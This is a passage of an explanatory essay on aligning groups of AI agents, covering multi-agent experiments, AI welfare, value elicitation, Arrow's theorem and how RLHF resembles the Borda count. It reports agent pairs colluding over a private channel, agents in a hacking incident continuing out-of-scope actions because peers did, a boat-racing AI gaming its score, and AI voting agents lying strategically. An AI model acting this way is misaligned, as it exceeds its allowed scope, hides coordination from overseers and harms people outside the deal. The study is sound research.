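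The gap between teams and single agents depends heavily on the model. The table gives Shen and colleagues' estimates of the average gap for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
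| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With the newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two settings and stayed the same in the third. The GPT models tested mostly showed no gap, in one case because single agents also scored badly on ethics. So teams aren't always worse than their members, but a single agent behaving well doesn't guarantee that a team will.

These teams each had one client and one goal, so they are closer to a single tool than to an ecosystem. By the business measure, the Opus 4.1 teams served their clients better than single agents did. The borrowers, voters and patients who would lose from their proposals had no agent in the discussion. The experiment therefore adds a point missing from the original argument, that even when everyone's agent is faithful, better service to a principal can come at other people's expense.

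De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that copy one another. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as globalism and nationalism or cats and dogs, mostly in groups of 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and said which of the two it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and gave no reasons.

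Two numbers describe the behaviour well for almost all models and opinions. Let m be the group's balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split will pick the first opinion 69 percent of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided will drift toward it. But if about 94 percent of the group already hold the second opinion, an agent will pick the first only about 6 percent of the time, and the group will stay where it is. With β at 2, a leaning above about 0.27 would be strong enough to free the group.

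One of the models, Gemma 3 27B, showed this pattern when its agents chose between classifying people by gender self-identification and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly divided settled on self-identification, but when 45 of the 50 agents started out favoring biological sex, nearly every group stayed there. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always returned to renewables. According to the fitted formula, groups could get stuck against their own leaning on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs for this model, about 60 percent for a Gemini model and about 30 percent for a GPT model. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then later removed them. Adding 35 of these to 50 ordinary agents was enough to flip opinion on the gender question permanently.

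The word "misaligned" in the title may mislead readers, because an opinion counts as aligned here if the group settles on it from an even start, whether or not it is a good opinion. Conformity could equally keep a group in a better position than its members lean toward. Groups reversed only when the researchers started them with a majority on the other side or added agents that never changed their minds. Still, the experiment shows that a group can remain in a state that hardly any of its members would have chosen from an even start, which tests of single agents wouldn't reveal.

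The third experiment offers weaker evidence. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents a shared goal in tasks such as scheduling meetings or allocating software jobs, then opened a private channel between two of them without telling them to collude. It measured how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have had, given the others' choices, and compared the pair with the rest of the group. The pair's advantage was larger with the private channel in 11 of 19 models. A fair coin tossed 19 times lands heads at least 11 times in about a third of cases, so this count alone can't show that the channel mattered. The private conversations looked clearly more collusive in only two of the models.

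When the researchers instructed the pair to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the group's result worsened more than it had without the instruction. Großmann writes in summary that private communication can lead uninstructed agents to pursue conflicting goals and reduce the group's performance. That seems stronger than these numbers support. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

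AI agents have also copied one another's bad behaviour outside studies designed to test for it. Großmann cites an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigation found that agents in a hacking incident kept doing things they recognised as out of scope, partly because their peers were doing them.

Großmann cautions that the experiments don't share one definition of alignment, and that none of them shows its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The experiments therefore can't refute the claim that perfectly aligned agents would also do well together. Pigou's example can refute it if "aligned" means "faithful to its principal", because his drivers' agents are flawless by that standard.

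### Agents that care about everyone

The only way left to save the argument is to ask more of each agent. Suppose every navigation agent tried to minimise the total travel time of all the drivers. Once half the drivers were on the second road, no agent would send another one there, and the average trip would take 45 minutes.

But these agents no longer serve only their own drivers. Half of them leave their drivers on the slow road, and a driver who noticed might switch to an agent that didn't. More importantly, a designer had to tell the agents to minimise total travel time, and could instead have told them to minimise the longest trip or to give extra weight to ambulances. Any of these instructions sets a standard for the whole road system that doesn't come from any one driver's wishes.

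So a standard for single agents can't replace a standard for the whole system. An inspector who tested Pigou's navigation agents one at a time would pass them all, because each finds the quickest road for its driver. To find the wasted 15 minutes, she would have to compare all the trips together with the trips the drivers could have had. That comparison is easy on Pigou's roads, where the even split makes nobody's trip longer. It is harder at the clinic, where a cap on each agent's bookings makes some residents wait longer so that others can wait less. The inspector could know exactly how well each agent serves its resident and still not know whether the town should adopt the cap.

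## Whose good counts and what it consists in

Before the inspector can compare gains and losses, she has to decide whose to count. The town's table covers 100 residents. Suppose that under direction A, drivers whose agents lose the bidding for road space detour through the next village, where the traffic keeps people awake. The table leaves out the villagers, the hedgehogs on the village road, the children who will live beside it in fifty years, and the AI agents that do the bidding.

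### Votes and interests

The town could vote on whether to include the villagers, but it would first have to decide whether the villagers may vote. If only residents vote, they have already treated the villagers as outsiders. If a committee decides who may vote, somebody must first decide who sits on the committee, which raises the same problem. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. A group can't decide who its members are by voting, because it must first decide who may vote.

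One popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) opens with a case from a novel by Neal Stephenson, in which a billionaire in Texas decides on his own to tackle climate change by firing projectiles from an enormous gun. He would be changing the climate for billions of people who have no say over what happens in Texas. The principle also gives the villagers a stronger claim to a say than its main rival, under which only people who must obey a rule should have a say in it, because the town's road rules don't bind anyone who stays in the village.

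But the all-affected principle is hard to apply. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether it covers every interest or only especially significant ones, and whether a merely probable or possible effect is enough. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that a possible effect has to be enough, because otherwise the principle is circular. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To escape the circle, the electorate must include everyone whom any available decision might affect. That group is huge for most decisions, so the principle may give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Some critics agree that this is the only coherent reading and conclude that the principle can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for.

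The principle also gives votes to people who seem to have no claim to them. A baker may lose half his income when a second bakery opens, but few people think he should have a vote on whether it opens.

Much of this difficulty goes away if we separate having a vote from having one's good count. A baby can't vote, but harm to a baby counts against a direction as much as harm to its mother does. The inspector can work out whose good counts without holding a vote. She needs reasons to think that someone's life can go better or worse and that the direction would affect it. The villagers pass this test, and so does the baker, though the town may still welcome the second bakery because of what its customers gain. Hedgehogs also pass if they can suffer, even though they can't vote.

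When a decision does go to a vote, proxies could represent beings who can't take part, such as future generations, as Arrhenius mentions in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. This raises a smaller version of the boundary problem, because someone has to appoint a proxy for hedgehogs, for example, and decide how many votes that proxy gets.

### People who may never exist

Future people who will exist whatever the town does are in much the same position as the villagers. People who will exist only if the town takes one direction are harder to account for. Suppose B would make the town such a good place to raise a family that couples would have 50 children they wouldn't otherwise have had. These children will have good lives if the town chooses B, but if it chooses A, nobody will have missed out, because the children will never exist. So the inspector can't complete her list of affected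 people until the town has made the decision the list was meant to inform.

Some philosophers hold that morality requires us to make people happy but not to create happy people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a strict version of this view, on which we have duties only to people who already exist, gives us no moral reason to protect later generations from climate change. They think most people would reject it for that reason. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight. Asymmetric versions count a possible person's misery as a reason against creating her, but don't count her happiness as a reason in favour, so 50 happy children wouldn't strengthen the case for B, although 50 miserable children would weaken it.

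The inspector can at least record separately how B would treat people who will exist anyway and what lives it would add. Whether the added lives make B better depends partly on how she combines the welfare of different people.

### Whether AI systems have welfare

The town's AI agents pursue goals, but they could do so without having welfare, as the company that cleaned up a mine did. Whether an agent can fare well or badly depends on what welfare consists in, and philosophers disagree about that even for people. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. On preference theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, things like knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

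If hedonism is right, an AI system has welfare only if it feels something. Preference theories seem easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom note that if preferences are whatever helps explain goal-directed behaviour, a machine can have them without being conscious. But an engineer could build a machine whose only preference was that at least fourteen stars exist. It would always have everything it wanted, yet it is hard to believe that its life would be going very well. Some preference theorists therefore add conditions, such as that the being endorses its preferences or feels joy when it satisfies them. The condition about joy makes consciousness necessary again. Objective-list theories face a similar doubt, because a machine might know more than any person, but it isn't clear that knowledge can benefit something that feels nothing.

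The main argument for taking AI welfare seriously appeals to similarity. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their bodies are made of. If so, we can't dismiss a machine merely because it runs on silicon. But we can apply the principle only if we know that the experiences are the same, and a language model's output is poor evidence of that. A model trained on human writing can produce fluent descriptions of pain whether or not it feels any. Theories of consciousness don't help much yet either. As Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that extremely simple programs are conscious, which is a reason to doubt those theories.

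AI companies have responded to this uncertainty in different ways. In August 2025, Anthropic allowed some of its Claude models to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued that there was no evidence of consciousness in current systems, and that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious because people would start campaigning for their rights. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats the model's moral status as an open question. These companies sell AI, and they took these positions without a reliable test for consciousness, because none exists. Anthropic's precaution may still be reasonable, since ending an abusive conversation does little harm.

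Having welfare may not be enough to qualify for a vote, just as it isn't enough for a baby. In a chapter of *The Boundary Problem*, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg consider whether AI could join an electorate. They look at its "patiency" (roughly, whether others can harm or wrong it), its agency, and its relation to the group. A bidding agent in the town clearly has some agency, but its patiency is in doubt.

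### Copies and equal shares

If some AI systems have welfare, the town will find it hard to give every being an equal share. Suppose it divides £1 million a year equally among its 100 residents, so that each gets £10,000. If a firm then starts 900 copies of an AI agent that has welfare, each share falls to £1,000, which may be plenty for an agent but isn't enough for a person to live on. Equal votes would also be a problem, because a firm could outvote all the residents by running 101 copies of an agent that favoured direction C.

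The town could instead give resources to whoever would benefit most, but this might be even worse for the residents. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so a town that tried to produce as much life as possible would give all its resources to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than any human at turning resources into well-being.

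*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the original paper doesn't distinguish a single being that gains more than any human from a population that gains more because it is large. The distinction affects which remedies would work. A limit on copying would deal with the firm's 900 agents, but not with one mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain and so had a thousand years of experience each calendar year.

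Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept if people could reproduce as quickly as digital minds could. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably issue permits, or make parents set aside enough money to support each child before making it. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might require a person and all their duplicates to share a single vote.

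Sharing a vote seems fair to the other voters, but it is less clearly fair to the duplicates. If a person made 99 of them, each would have a hundredth of a vote because of a decision they had no part in. Shulman and Bostrom also propose that how a being came into existence makes no difference to its moral status, which is hard to reconcile with giving it so little political power. (They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person.) Once the copies exist, the town must either treat them as less than equal or let whoever copies fastest control it. It therefore seems better to restrict copying in advance, because preventing a copy from being made leaves nobody with a fraction of a vote.

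### What an agent could aim at

If the town counts only people for now, it still has to decide what counts as good for them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things an AI agent could follow when acting for someone. Suppose a resident with a bad cough tells his agent to "book the next free appointment".

| What the agent follows | What it does |
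|---|---|
| Instructions | Books the next free appointment, which is with a foot specialist |
| Expressed intentions | Books the next free appointment with a doctor who treats coughs |
| Revealed preferences | Books an afternoon next week, because he has skipped every morning appointment this year |
| Informed preferences | Books tomorrow morning, because he would want that if he knew he might have pneumonia |
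| Interests | Books tomorrow morning, even if he would rather stay in bed knowing the risk |
| Values | Leaves tomorrow's slot for a sicker neighbour, because he believes the sickest should go first |

An AI that follows instructions literally can go wrong. Gabriel describes one that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and circled endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. An AI that acts on its user's intentions avoids this mistake, but the user may intend something foolish or cruel. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values, because principles can combine a user's directions with limits that protect the user and other people. He concedes that somebody must then choose the principles.

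### For and against preferences

The case for preferences starts from respect for people's own judgement. If a resident spends her evenings playing cards instead of learning Greek, she probably knows better than the mayor what she enjoys. A town that follows preferences also doesn't need an official theory of the good life, so residents who disagree about religion or art could all accept its approach. And agents can observe choices as people make them, whereas nobody can observe flourishing directly.

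People's choices don't always show what is good for them. One resident gambles because he is addicted, and another buys a useless medicine because the label misled her. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. A record of her choices can't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. Gabriel adds that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little. So if the poorest residents have stopped asking for a doctor, the town shouldn't conclude that they don't need one.

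A defender of preferences could reply that this shows only that behaviour is a bad guide to what people really prefer. A gambler who wishes he could stop has a preference that his gambling doesn't reveal. This seems right, and it suggests following the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned well. That change deals with the useless medicine. But as Gabriel says, following David Hume, a fully informed person could still want almost anything, including harm to himself or others. Someone who knew all the facts could also devote his life to counting blades of grass. Most people would find it hard to believe that this was good for him, but the revised theory implies that it was.

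The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen developed, looks instead at what people are able to do and be. Suppose two residents never visit the clinic, one because she is healthy and the other because her wheelchair doesn't fit through the door. Only the second lacks a capability, even though both behave the same way. The approach leaves people free to choose, since a town can widen the door without making anybody go through it. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about which ends are rational, and reports that capability measures have won some support across cultures. But someone still has to decide which capabilities matter, and whose should come first when the clinic can't afford both a wider door and another nurse.

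### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues argue that every repair of this kind relies on a view about what is good for people that comes from outside the theory of preferences. For example, some economists exclude choices that people make under addiction, but a ranking of options can't show which conditions should disqualify a choice. Edelman and colleagues would prefer to represent people's values directly, using "thick models of value". These record why someone cares about a thing and how it relates to other things they care about, so that a user or an institution can tell a lasting value from a passing urge.

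Their main illustration starts with a social media user who wants meaningful connection with other people. The platform's recommender system can't observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as how long she scrolls. The company that runs the system looks at daily active users, and the market looks at the company's quarterly revenue. A user who scrolls alone until two in the morning may score higher at every level than one who arranges a dinner with friends and closes the app. This can happen without anyone lying or disobeying, because each level can serve the target above it perfectly well. Edelman and colleagues don't measure how much is lost at each step.

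Edelman and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much it improved the users' lives by their own standards. This would require a measure of flourishing that companies couldn't game, and Edelman and colleagues list its design as an open problem. They also describe thick models in general as still mostly theoretical.

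They think writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the AI may decide differently each time.

### The moral graph study

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report an early trial of the idea in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old behave, or a user asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

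A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked about a real choice they had made and what they had attended to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, which matter to them as part of living well and not merely as a means. When choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, you might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy reflects a value. The chatbot wrote each person's value on a card, which they could correct.

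To compare values, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about someone who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, which gives more credit to arrows from values that themselves rank highly. If people judge tact wiser than bluntness, and respect wiser than tact, then respect gains from both judgements.

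In the follow-up survey, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Participants whose first answers were strongly ideological felt as well represented as the rest. The method also scored better on the survey questions than two comparison exercises in which people voted on one another's comments, although people may simply enjoy being interviewed patiently more than voting on comments.

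The comparisons between values are weaker evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to imply that the character had become wiser, so some participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could have influenced the results and that the method might work less well outside the United States. They also hadn't yet shown that people would prefer an AI trained on the graph. In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues, including all three original researchers, used the 2024 trial as their main case study, but still listed as open questions whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations and whether values collected this way can guide an agent reliably.

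### Whether the filter is neutral

All these repairs face the objection that anyone who filters people's preferences brings in their own values. Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain the form of values, not their content. They compare their models to a grammar, which rules out some strings of words without determining what anyone says.

One of the interviews tests this reply. A Christian participant began by writing that abortion would be murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their own religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow false religions. The chatbot assured her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's interactions with her. This assurance was odd, because the study was about how ChatGPT should respond to everyone. She accepted the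 card "only with fellow Christians". Part of what she had wanted to express was a claim about which religion is true, and the card changed that content into a value that followers of any religion could share.

The same thing could happen to claims about justice. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and they design their interviews to find the personal values behind such statements. By that definition, an abolitionist's belief that slavery must end is ideological. An interviewer might learn that she pays attention to the suffering of enslaved people. The resulting card would be accurate but would omit her main point, that nobody may own another person. Edelman and colleagues count the rejection of slavery as moral progress that a good model should be able to recognise. They also want models of norms, which could perhaps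 express her point, but a moral graph contains only values.

So the reply succeeds only in part. The format leaves room for a wide range of values, including religious ones, and a grammar for values is far less restrictive than a list of approved values. But it favours people whose deepest concerns are personal and easy to reconcile with other people's. A better defence is that doing without a filter also favours some values. A platform that counts every click gives a compulsion the same weight as a considered choice, and a survey designer decides which comparisons are worth asking about. If every method favours some values, it helps to have one whose assumptions are explicit and that lets people correct what it records about them.

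The filter can strongly affect the final choice. In the town's table, group 1 ranks A first because each of its 40 members has a welfare of 10 under free bidding. Suppose the inspector decides that half of this is the compulsive thrill of watching their agents win auctions, and so shouldn't count. Their welfare under A falls to 5, below the 6 they would get under B. B is then best for 75 of the 100 residents, up from 35. The members of group 1 enjoy the auctions and don't think they need protection from them, so they will question the inspector's right to discount that enjoyment.

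## Majority rankings and Arrow's theorem

To avoid arguments about whose enjoyment counts, the inspector might ask residents only to rank the three directions. Residents can then rank them for any reason, and nobody has to judge whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss. The simplest way to turn 100 rankings into a decision is to compare the directions two at a time and follow the majority.

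This doesn't work in the town. A beats B by 65 votes to 35, because groups 1 and 3 both prefer A. B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Whichever direction the town chooses, a majority would rather have a different one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the residents' assembly holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining direction, the result depends on the order. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A faces C first, C wins and then loses to B. A chair who knows the rankings can make any direction win by holding it back for the second vote.

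### Arrow's conditions

Perhaps majority voting is just the wrong rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow took a more general approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out in detail. Instead of testing rules one at a time, he listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. A rule here is any procedure that takes everyone's ranking of the options and returns a social ranking, an ordering of the options for the whole group. His conditions, in their modern form, are:

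- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The social ranking is complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options (ties are allowed), and if it puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the social ranking (unanimity).
- The social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
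- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows, whatever anyone else prefers.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the one requiring a complete and transitive ranking, because it can produce cycles.

### Why the conditions conflict

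One standard proof defines a group as decisive if the social ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. The whole town is decisive by unanimity. The proof then shows that if a rule meets the first four conditions, every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, so some single person must be decisive.

1. A group that prevails on one pair prevails on all of them. Suppose a group gets A ranked above B even when everyone else prefers B to A. Let its members rank the options A, B, C, and let everyone else put B first and order A and C however they like. The social ranking puts A above B because the group prevails, and B above C by unanimity, so it puts A above C. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank A against C, and outsiders could have ranked those two in any order. So the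 group is decisive for A over C. The same argument with the options' roles changed covers every other pair.
2. Part of any decisive group with two or more members is also decisive. Divide the group into two parts. Let the first part rank the options A, B, C, the second part B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both parts rank B above C, so the social ranking does too. If it also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, then B must be above A as well as above C, so the second part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers A to B. By step 1, whichever part prevailed is decisive.
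3. Repeating step 2 produces ever smaller decisive groups. In a town of 100 people, this ends with a decisive group of one, who is a dictator.

The rankings in step 2 are those of the town's three groups, so the proof relies on Condorcet's cycle. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule meeting the other four conditions will, for some combination of rankings, produce a cycle that runs through every option, so that no option is even second best. In *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) gives a different proof for rankings without ties. He starts from rankings for which nobody acts as a dictator and rearranges them in ways that, by independence, can't change the social ranking. Eventually everyone prefers the option at the bottom of the social ranking to the one at the top, which violates unanimity.

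Since the conditions can't all hold, a town that wants a rule must give up at least one of them.

### Dictators and vetoes

One way to try to avoid a dictator is to accept a slightly less consistent ranking. Arrow's conditions require ties to be transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. Suppose the town drops this requirement and keeps transitivity only for strict preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows creates what he called a liberum veto oligarchy, a group whose members prevail whenever they agree and can each stop the social ranking from going against their own strict preference.

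If only a few residents are oligarchs, the rest have good reason to object. If every resident is an oligarch, the town can rank one direction above another only when nobody objects. Its three directions would then all tie, because no move between them is a Pareto improvement.

### Options on a line

Arrow required a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, even though the town has only one actual combination, because people choose a rule before they know everyone's preferences. Choosing the rule first is also practical, because if the town chose it after seeing the rankings, each side would argue for the rule that let it win.

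But people sometimes know in advance that certain rankings won't occur. Suppose the town only has to decide how many appointments each agent may hold at once, from one to five. Each resident has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black called such preferences single-peaked. In 1948 he showed that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle.

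The winner is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite has as many voters' favourites below it as above it. If her favourite is two, she and everyone who wants fewer will vote against any higher number, and together they are a majority. She and everyone who wants more are likewise a majority against any lower number.

This works well for a single number, but the town's three directions don't lie on a line. If they did, the middle one couldn't be anybody's last choice, because people who favour one end would prefer the middle to the far end. But C is last for group 1, A for group 2 and B for group 3. If the directions are ordered from least control to most, as free bidding, allocation by rule and a cap, group 3 prefers both ends to the middle, perhaps because its members dislike the assembly's meetings more than they dislike either bidding or limits.

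Most directions for an ecosystem also affect who gets what, which makes cycles hard to avoid. Suppose the town divides a budget among its three groups, and residents care only about their own group's share. Any two groups form a majority. So however the town divides the money, at least one group gets some, and the other two can outvote it and split its share between them.

Discussion may reduce cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 evidence from Christian List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes makes preferences more nearly single-peaked. Residents who talk for long enough might agree on what the choice is mainly about, even if they still disagree about the answer. But a chair could get a similar result by persuading everyone to think only about waiting times, so fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better deliberation.

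### Unanimity against private choice

Unanimity conflicts with another principle that many people accept, though it looks like the hardest condition to give up, since it seems perverse for a town to reject something that every resident prefers. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the principle that some choices belong to one person. If you want your walls pink rather than white, society should let you have them pink even if most people would prefer them white. Sen asks what happens if at least two people each have the final say over just one such pair of options.

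His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. According to an Econlib article, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd enjoy it. Mr Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
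| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that decision is his, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd may likewise decide whether he or nobody reads it, and he wants to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by unanimity "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". These rankings form a cycle without majority voting or an independence condition.

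The situation resembles the clinic, where two faithful agents each held three slots and left both residents worse off. If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it. They could sign a contract requiring Prude to read it, but somebody would have to check that he did, and such monitoring would be odd in a liberal society.

Another reply is that unanimity shouldn't cover this case, because the men agree only because they have preferences about each other's private reading. On this view, people should use unanimity to choose a code of rights, and then accept what others do within it. This seems the better reply, but the town could no longer say that one outcome is better than another just because everyone prefers it, and it would need an account of which matters are private before it counted any votes.

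### The Borda count

Most methods of combining rankings give up independence instead. According to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow is that a rule that uses only rankings must let the comparison of A with B depend partly on other options to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

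The best-known example is the Borda count, named after a contemporary of Condorcet. With three options, each resident gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. In the town, A scores 105, B scores 110 and C scores 85, so B wins. But if C then turned out to be illegal, the residents would choose A over B by 65 to 35, even though their opinions hadn't changed.

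This happens because the Borda count uses C to estimate how much people care. The 65 residents who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other, so each gives A a lead of one point. The 35 who prefer B put C in between, so each gives B a lead of two. The larger lead might be reasonable evidence that the 35 feel more strongly. The political theorist Gerry Mackie makes a similar point about the US presidential election of 2000. Voters' views of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, but Arrow's condition also excludes their views of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

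However, people can tamper with this evidence by adding options. Suppose a supporter of free bidding proposes a fourth direction, free bidding with a monthly report, and everyone ranks it just below A. First place is now worth three points, and A wins with 205 to 145 each for B and C, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three directions.

Residents can also manipulate the result by lying. If ten members of group 1 falsely rank the three original directions A, C, B, the scores become 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C, and their favourite, A, wins. If all 40 members do this, C, the direction they like least, wins with 125. Borda is said to have replied to this kind of criticism that he had designed his method for honest people.

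### Strategic voting

A better rule won't solve the problem. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a companion to Arrow's theorem. It covers rules that accept any rankings and pick one winner without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one person always gets her favourite of the options that can win, or someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

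The theorem doesn't show that such opportunities are common or easy to spot. Few residents would work out that ten of them should lie and 40 shouldn't. But if AI agents voted on their behalf, an agent with good estimates of the other rankings could work this out, and lying might be the most faithful way to serve its resident.

Residents gain nothing by lying if their preferences are single-peaked and the median favourite wins. A resident who wants a lower number than the median can't bring the result down by naming an even lower one. A lottery also removes the reason to lie. The town could draw one resident's ballot at random and adopt that person's first choice, giving A a 40 percent chance, B 35 percent and C 25 percent. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter does best by having named their true first choice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice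 Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method like this is also immune to lying when the result is an AI system's behaviour, provided that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The same holds if people vote separately on each kind of decision the system will face. But a draw could impose a direction that only one resident in 100 wants, and many people would find that hard to accept for a choice that lasts decades.

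### Training AI on many people's judgements

Developers combine people's rankings when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer fits a reward model that scores responses to predict these choices, then trains the AI to produce responses with high scores. Pooling raters' answers can cancel out mistakes when they disagree because some misread the prompt, but when they disagree because they have different values, the scores amount to a social ranking, even if nobody meant to make one.

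Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on which voting rules this resembles. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response y to response z is

P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where r is a response's score. A response that leads by two points should win about 88 percent of the time. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own score. The best-fitting scores then rank the responses exactly as the Borda count would. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. If the town's residents compared random pairs of directions, B would win 55 percent of its comparisons, A 52.5 percent and C 42.5 percent. The reward model would therefore favour B, even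 though most residents prefer A to B.

Many developers first replace each set of judgements with the majority's verdict. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the town, each direction wins one contest, so all three tie. The rule also treats a 51 to 49 majority the same as a 99 to 1 majority.

Because standard training resembles the Borda count, it violates independence and is sensitive to near-copies. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many paraphrases are in the sample. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours, which works in theory but requires a definition of "close".

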